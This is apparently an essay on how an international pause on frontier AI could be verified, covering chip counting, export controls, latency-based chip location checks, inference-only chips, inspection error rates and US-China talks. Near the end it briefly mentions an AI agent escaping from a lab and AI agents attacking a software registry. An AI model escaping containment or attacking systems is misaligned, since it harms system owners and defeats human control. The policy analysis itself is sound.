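Arms control usually needs a way to detect cheating. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, argued that this would be much harder for AI than for earlier weapons. "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos," they wrote. The inputs to training are general-purpose, and a developer that secretly continues while others pause could take the lead. They distinguish detecting a violation from the higher standard of verifying that everyone has complied, and think even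 detection would be difficult.

Favaro and Clark write that a single company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front. In June, Anthropic pledged to slow down if its rivals did. That pledge depends on checks that would probably come from peer laboratories, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock*. Favaro and Clark cite the INF Treaty as proof that verification can work, but note that such systems took decades to build and that AI developers do not have that long. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* concludes from these difficulties that the history of arms control is an inadequate model for the future.

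The comparison with silos is fair, but silos were the easiest case of the nuclear era. In 1972 the superpowers limited missile launchers rather than warheads, largely because satellites could count launchers. The missiles covered by the INF Treaty travelled on trucks and were much easier to hide than silos, so negotiators banned the whole class, which meant a single sighting would prove a violation, and arranged for the factories to be monitored. They did not try to verify what happened to the nuclear warheads, which each side could remove before destroying a missile. Similarly, negotiators left underground tests out of the 1963 test ban because they were hard to verify. Negotiators chose limits that they could check and that were closely enough related to what they feared.

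Computer chips are the obvious thing to monitor under an AI agreement. A frontier training run needs a huge number of them, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Spreading the work over many small sites would not reduce the number of chips needed and would probably raise it, because the sites would lose time exchanging data. A country training a frontier model in secret would therefore have to hide its chip purchases and power use as well as the run itself. This answers much of the worry about a secret developer that starts from nothing.

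Counting chips would help inspectors detect a large new developer, but it would do much less to show that a known developer with its own chips, such as Google, had stopped restricted work. Inspectors would still not know what the chips were being used for. Similarly, the Americans knew during the war that Japan had the battleship Yamato, but did not learn the true size of its guns until the fighting was over. Better algorithms would also weaken a limit on chips over time, as they weaken compute thresholds.

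The historical record also supports quick agreements more than Favaro and Clark acknowledge. The final negotiations on the test ban took less than two weeks once both sides gave up on banning underground tests. American inspectors were at work in the Soviet Union within months of the INF Treaty taking effect. The decades were spent building satellites, experience and trust, some of which governments could reuse. Governments could probably agree on a narrow AI rule covering something easy to observe faster than on a general pause.

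An AI agreement would need faster enforcement than the INF Treaty had. The United States accused Russia of violating the treaty in 2014 and left it five years later, without the two sides having agreed on the facts about the missile in dispute. Both had thousands of other warheads, so they could tolerate a long dispute, but AI developers only a few months apart could not. Favaro and Clark write that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. The INF Treaty had a joint commission for disputes, but nobody could issue a ruling that bound both sides.

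## Tools that reach developers who have not agreed

The treaties on mines and fallout influenced outsiders mostly by example. Governments also have tools that affect developers that have not agreed to any rules. Some reward careful conduct, for instance by making it a condition of selling in a large market. Others take away something the developer needs, such as chips, which slows the developer but gives it no new reason to be careful.

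### Access to the European market

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and tell the provider to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

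A foreign developer can change its product everywhere, change it only in Europe, or leave the European market. The legal scholar Anu Bradford explained in *The Brussels Effect* (2020) that companies often apply European rules worldwide because Europe is too large a market to give up and one version of a product can be cheaper than two. The Commission's new powers have hardly any track record yet, but companies have faced the same choice under other European rules.

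| Case | What the company did | Reach of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Apple and the common-charger law, 2023 | Put a USB-C port on new iPhones | Worldwide |
| Apple and the Digital Markets Act, 2024 | Allowed rival app stores | EU only |
| Facebook and EU privacy law, 2018 | Moved about 1.5 billion users outside Europe off its Irish contract | EU protections stayed in Europe |
| OpenAI and Italy's privacy regulator, 2023 | Withdrew ChatGPT for four weeks, then added privacy controls | Some in Italy or Europe, some worldwide |
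| Meta and its image-reading Llama models, 2024 | Refused to license them to EU companies | Withdrawal |

When the EU required USB-C charging ports on phones, Apple would have had to build two kinds of iPhone to keep its old port elsewhere, but it can change its software country by country. AI models have features of both hardware and software. A company usually trains one model and sells it worldwide, so a European rule on testing the model or protecting its weights makes customers everywhere safer. A rule on which requests the model must refuse can end up changing the model's behavior only in Europe, because the company can switch filters on by country. An attacker elsewhere could then use the unfiltered version against a European hospital.

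A developer could just as easily confine a mandatory wait before release to Europe. Suppose a three-month wait would cost it €3 billion in sales worldwide but €0.5 billion in Europe alone. The developer will launch late in Europe and on time everywhere else. The EU can therefore make global companies handle their models more carefully, but it has little control over how fast they build new ones.

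The EU also has little power over a developer that earns nothing there. A Chinese company can publish a model's weights on servers at home, and the Commission cannot recall the copies that Europeans download. Since Europe has no developer at the frontier, its rules do little to give it a lead. When they reduce risk, they do so by making companies more careful, mainly those that already wanted European customers.

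### Chips as a brake on outsiders

A developer can do without European customers more easily than without chips. American export controls let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to Chinese buyers under licence but bar the more advanced Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Few H200s are now going to China, where Nvidia has stopped selling them. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" while China builds its own chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

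Chinese firms can also rent chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for some shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). An operator that already has the chips may need a licence before it starts serving such a company.

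Amodei's second essay asks Congress for three more bills, which Zvi also supports.

| Bill | What it would do | Change or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; restrict Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad | As introduced, it gave Congress 30 days to block individual licences |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad | Nvidia's industry group called tracking untested and possibly infeasible |
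| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop selling China chipmaking tools, then impose controls on their companies directly | Lawmakers replaced a ban on servicing certain machines in China with a permit requirement |

All three measures were close to becoming law in early December. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, they survived negotiations over the annual defence bill after the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval they needed. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has every year for half a century. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied to have a similar measure removed from that year's bill. The company has since lost much of its influence in Washington, amid a scandal over its chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export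 controls in defense bill* (2026) also links the momentum to the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections. Tiahrt, a former congressman, argues in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) for leaving the measures out to protect the American chip industry.

#### Smuggling and location checks

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Chip Security Act, estimates that about 140,000 advanced chips, worth $5–7 billion, were diverted to China in 2024. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave the same central estimate, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Diverted chips could therefore be a small or a large part of China's supply. David Feith told the Senate Banking Committee in June that "vast quantities" of the best American AI technology appear to have reached China (Feith 2026).

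A server can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip in Beijing needs at least about 30 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore, about 4,500 km away. If the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 750 km of the server. A slow network can make a chip look farther away than it is, but a distant chip cannot look close unless someone has extracted its key.

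If a smuggler disconnects a chip from the internet, the exporter learns that the chip has stopped responding but not where it is. Nvidia weakened its own side's claim that tracking may be impossible when it announced that foreign companies renting out its chips must install software that can locate the chips. Tracking still does not show who is renting a chip or why, so the rules on remote access matter.

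China may also develop its own substitutes for chips it cannot buy. "China makes chips too," Trump said in November, while favouring sales of older chips only, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent thinks Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. Lawfare reports that Beijing has both approved and held back imports of the disputed chips, so it apparently wanted self-sufficiency even when Washington was willing to sell. Export controls will therefore probably have the most effect over the next few years.

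#### The same control, a lead or a slowdown

Feith supports chip controls to help the United States win the AI race. Bessent says American labs must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Amodei wants the controls so that American labs can slow down without falling behind. The same controls can serve either to win the race or to slow down, because they delay Chinese labs and leave American labs to decide how to use the extra time.

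Suppose American labs are seven months ahead and controls cut Chinese labs to half speed. The table shows where both would stand a year later.

| Chinese speed | American speed | Progress of the frontier | American lead after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Full | 12 months | 13 months |
| Half | Three-quarters | 9 months | 10 months |
| Half | Half | 6 months | 7 months |
| Full (no controls) | Half | 6 months | 1 month |

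In the first row, the controls nearly double the lead, but the frontier moves as fast as it would have without them. Chinese models may do less harm, but the most capable system is just as dangerous. In the third row, the frontier moves half as fast and the lead is intact. None of the three bills would move the United States from the first row to the third. That would take a separate limit on American developers, such as the speed limit Amodei proposes.

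The controls also apply regardless of how a Chinese lab behaves. If Moonshot adopted every safeguard Anthropic uses, it would still be unable to buy a Blackwell chip. The Montreal Protocol, by contrast, allowed countries outside the treaty to be exempted from its trade restrictions if they met its limits. A similar exemption from the chip controls for developers that accept outside tests and inspections would give them a reason to be careful. It would also give up part of the American lead, which is presumably why few people in Washington propose it.

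### Threatening to wreck a rival's project

A government could threaten sabotage when refusing to sell chips is not enough. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state close to dominating others through AI must expect its rivals to disrupt its training runs, first by cyberattack and if necessary by striking data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. The threat does not require the other state's agreement, and it lowers the expected reward for racing ahead.

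Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of the research organisation RAND objected in 2025 that the nuclear analogy fails and that the doctrine could make a crisis more likely. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone can see, whereas this doctrine would require a state to strike first, guessing how close its rival was to a breakthrough, and risk war if it guessed wrong. A developer that fears sabotage will also hide or fortify its data centres, which would make a later agreement harder to verify. Sabotage might delay a reckless developer, but it would not make that developer's next attempt safer.

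### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from universities and other institutions in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed pausing frontier AI training for perhaps ten years by changing which chips are made. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and would instead make inference-only chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training new ones. Two of the researchers, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the plan in an interview with Nautilus.

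A chip running a model only has to pass data forward through it. To train the model, the chip must also work backwards to calculate how much each weight contributed to the errors, then adjust the weights. Thousands of chips must constantly exchange these adjustments. An inference-only chip would restrict these extra operations while letting customers keep using current AI systems during a pause in training. Manufacturers could also make the chip run only models that had passed safety tests.

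The plan relies on a narrow supply chain for chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company makes the precision mirrors inside them. Several other components come from near-monopolies. China can build the second-best kind of printing machine but still needs foreign parts. Fithian concludes that a handful of governments could control the supply of new chips.

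Those governments would have to include the United States and China. The researchers study only the case in which each wants to pause if it can be confident that the other is pausing. Holliday adds that the United States could pause alone for a while, which might get China interested. If either refused and openly built up its own industry, the others could slow it down a great deal but probably not stop it. The plan is therefore a tool for making an agreement last, though it could also slow a state that stays out.

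Unlike export controls, the pause would bind American customers too, so it would freeze the American lead in installed chips rather than extend it. China would agree only if it preferred permanent second place to the risk of falling further behind, much as Japan did with battleships in 1922.

Some of the difficulties are technical. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they would take one to four years. It warns that developers could probably train models on some of today's inference chips, such as Amazon's Inferentia, without much effort, so future designs would have to be deliberately bad at training. Reinforcement learning poses a further problem because much of its computing goes into letting a model attempt tasks, which is inference. A cheating developer might do that part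 on permitted chips and need only a small hidden stock of other chips to update the model.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that controls on training would also matter less if dangerous models already existed, and that governments would then have to control how people run models. Chips that run only approved models would help, but whoever approved the models would hold great power over every developer.

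Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. Mint reports the usual objection, that the United States and China each fear falling behind too much to sustain a pause. Holliday replies that policymakers' views of what is reasonable could change quickly if AI-enabled attacks crippled important infrastructure. He may be right, but a government reacting to a disaster would still have to wait years for the new chips.

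### What inspectors could check

Until factories had replaced the old chips, inspectors would have to make sure nobody used them for training. Fithian thinks the scale of training would make this easier. OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, all at one site in Texas, and he says China as a whole has less hardware than OpenAI. Companies also create records when they make chips, sell them and write them off against tax.

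Those records have not stopped smuggling. The central estimate is that 140,000 chips were diverted in 2024, more than were used to train Astra. The smuggled chips were probably older and went to many buyers, so they do not amount to a secret frontier project. But smuggling on this scale means that a register built only from sales records would miss many chips.

Inspectors have to go inside a data center to find out what its chips are doing. Training produces heavy, constant traffic among thousands of chips, while answering users' questions mostly involves small groups, so inspectors could limit training by capping the traffic between groups. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent methods of checking. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three depend on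 people, including whistleblowers. Engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of these technologies, according to the paper.

Without such tests, nobody knows the error rates. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors check 200 data centres every month and one of them is training a forbidden model. Each check has a 50% chance of catching the cheat and a 1% chance of wrongly flagging an honest site. Over a five-month training run, inspectors would have a 97% chance of catching the cheat at least once, and about ten honest data centres would set off an alarm. Even a mediocre test can therefore catch a long training run, but only if governments let inspectors follow up every alarm, including those at honest sites. The 97% is optimistic, because a trick that fools one check will probably fool the next.

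Catching a developer who breaks the rules helps only if there is time to stop them. A LessWrong post, *AI breakout time*, applies an idea from the old nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. Breakout time is how long a violator would need to reach the forbidden capability, and it has to be longer than the time needed for detection and response combined. If a training run takes five months, inspectors need two months to confirm the violation and governments need two more to act, one month is left over. If better algorithms halve the computing required, the run finishes in two and a half months, before governments can act.

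Over a ten-year pause, this erosion could be severe. Epoch AI estimated that in the decade before 2024, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell about threefold a year. A pause would slow this progress because researchers need chips for experiments, but nobody knows by how much. The table starts from the 100,000 chips that trained Astra and shows how many chips could do the same job in later years.

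| Yearly fall in the compute required | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | about 40,000 chips | about 16,000 chips |
| 1.5-fold | about 13,000 chips | about 1,700 chips |
| 3-fold | about 400 chips | 2 chips |

In the first row, inspectors could probably keep up for the whole decade, but in the last, the pause would become impossible to verify within a few years. A pause on frontier training would therefore also need limits on algorithmic research, or an end date that depends on how fast that research advances. As the LessWrong post notes, negotiators would also have to choose between freezing every company at its present level and letting those behind catch up with the leader and stop there. Letting them catch up would give followers a reason to sign, but the leader would lose its advantage.

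### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Any of these checks would need China's consent, and the US and Chinese governments have only begun to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry said they held their first AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two leaders also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents.

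Before the next summit, in Shenzhen, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The public results of that summit, on 19 November, were more limited. Afterwards, Bessent reported that Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but gave no details or dates.

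No written statement from the talks contains the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's state news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding widens that agreement. Each side gives up little by agreeing, because neither general staff wants to lose control of its own forces and neither side can check whether the other complies.

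The alert channel may be more useful. An AI agent that escapes from a Chinese lab could reach American computers within hours, and a warning would let both countries contain it. But each side would have to admit its own failures, and developers can be reluctant to do that even within their own country, as OpenAI's silence about its agents' attack on a software registry in May shows.

The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid AI progress and to prepare verification measures. The preparation could start before the two governments agree on any limit, and probably should if the verification hardware takes one to four years to prepare. Trump may not want a limit, since he said at the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

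#### Amodei's ladder

Amodei's first essay ranks possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty, as AP describes.

| Agreement | What each side would give up | What the other side would have to check | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, dangerous uses such as biological weapons | Almost nothing | Whether public models refuse to help; secret programmes are much harder to see | Nothing announced |
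| Tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Some time and secrecy | Results on each released model | Exchange of testing practices planned |
| Speed limit on AI that builds better versions of itself | Part of its research speed | Work inside the labs | Nothing announced |
| Full pacing or a pause | Most of its progress | Chips and training runs | Nothing announced |

Amodei argues that slowing self-improvement from extremely fast to somewhat fast gives up "relatively little strategic advantage" while making AI much safer. He compares it with treaties that capped missile numbers but left each country its deterrent. The comparison is imperfect because a speed limit does not cap capability. If both countries slow down equally, the follower stays behind, so China would have reason to accept a limit only if it expected to fall even further behind without one. It might expect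 that if the country with the most chips gains the most from automated research.

Testing before release may be the most valuable thing the United States could get for a small concession. A test that kept even one dangerous Chinese open-weight model from being published would avert harm that no American rule can prevent. But the United States has little to offer in exchange. Chinese companies are ordering few of the H200 chips they are already allowed to buy. They would probably want Blackwell chips, which the AI Overwatch Act would rule out for at least 18 months.
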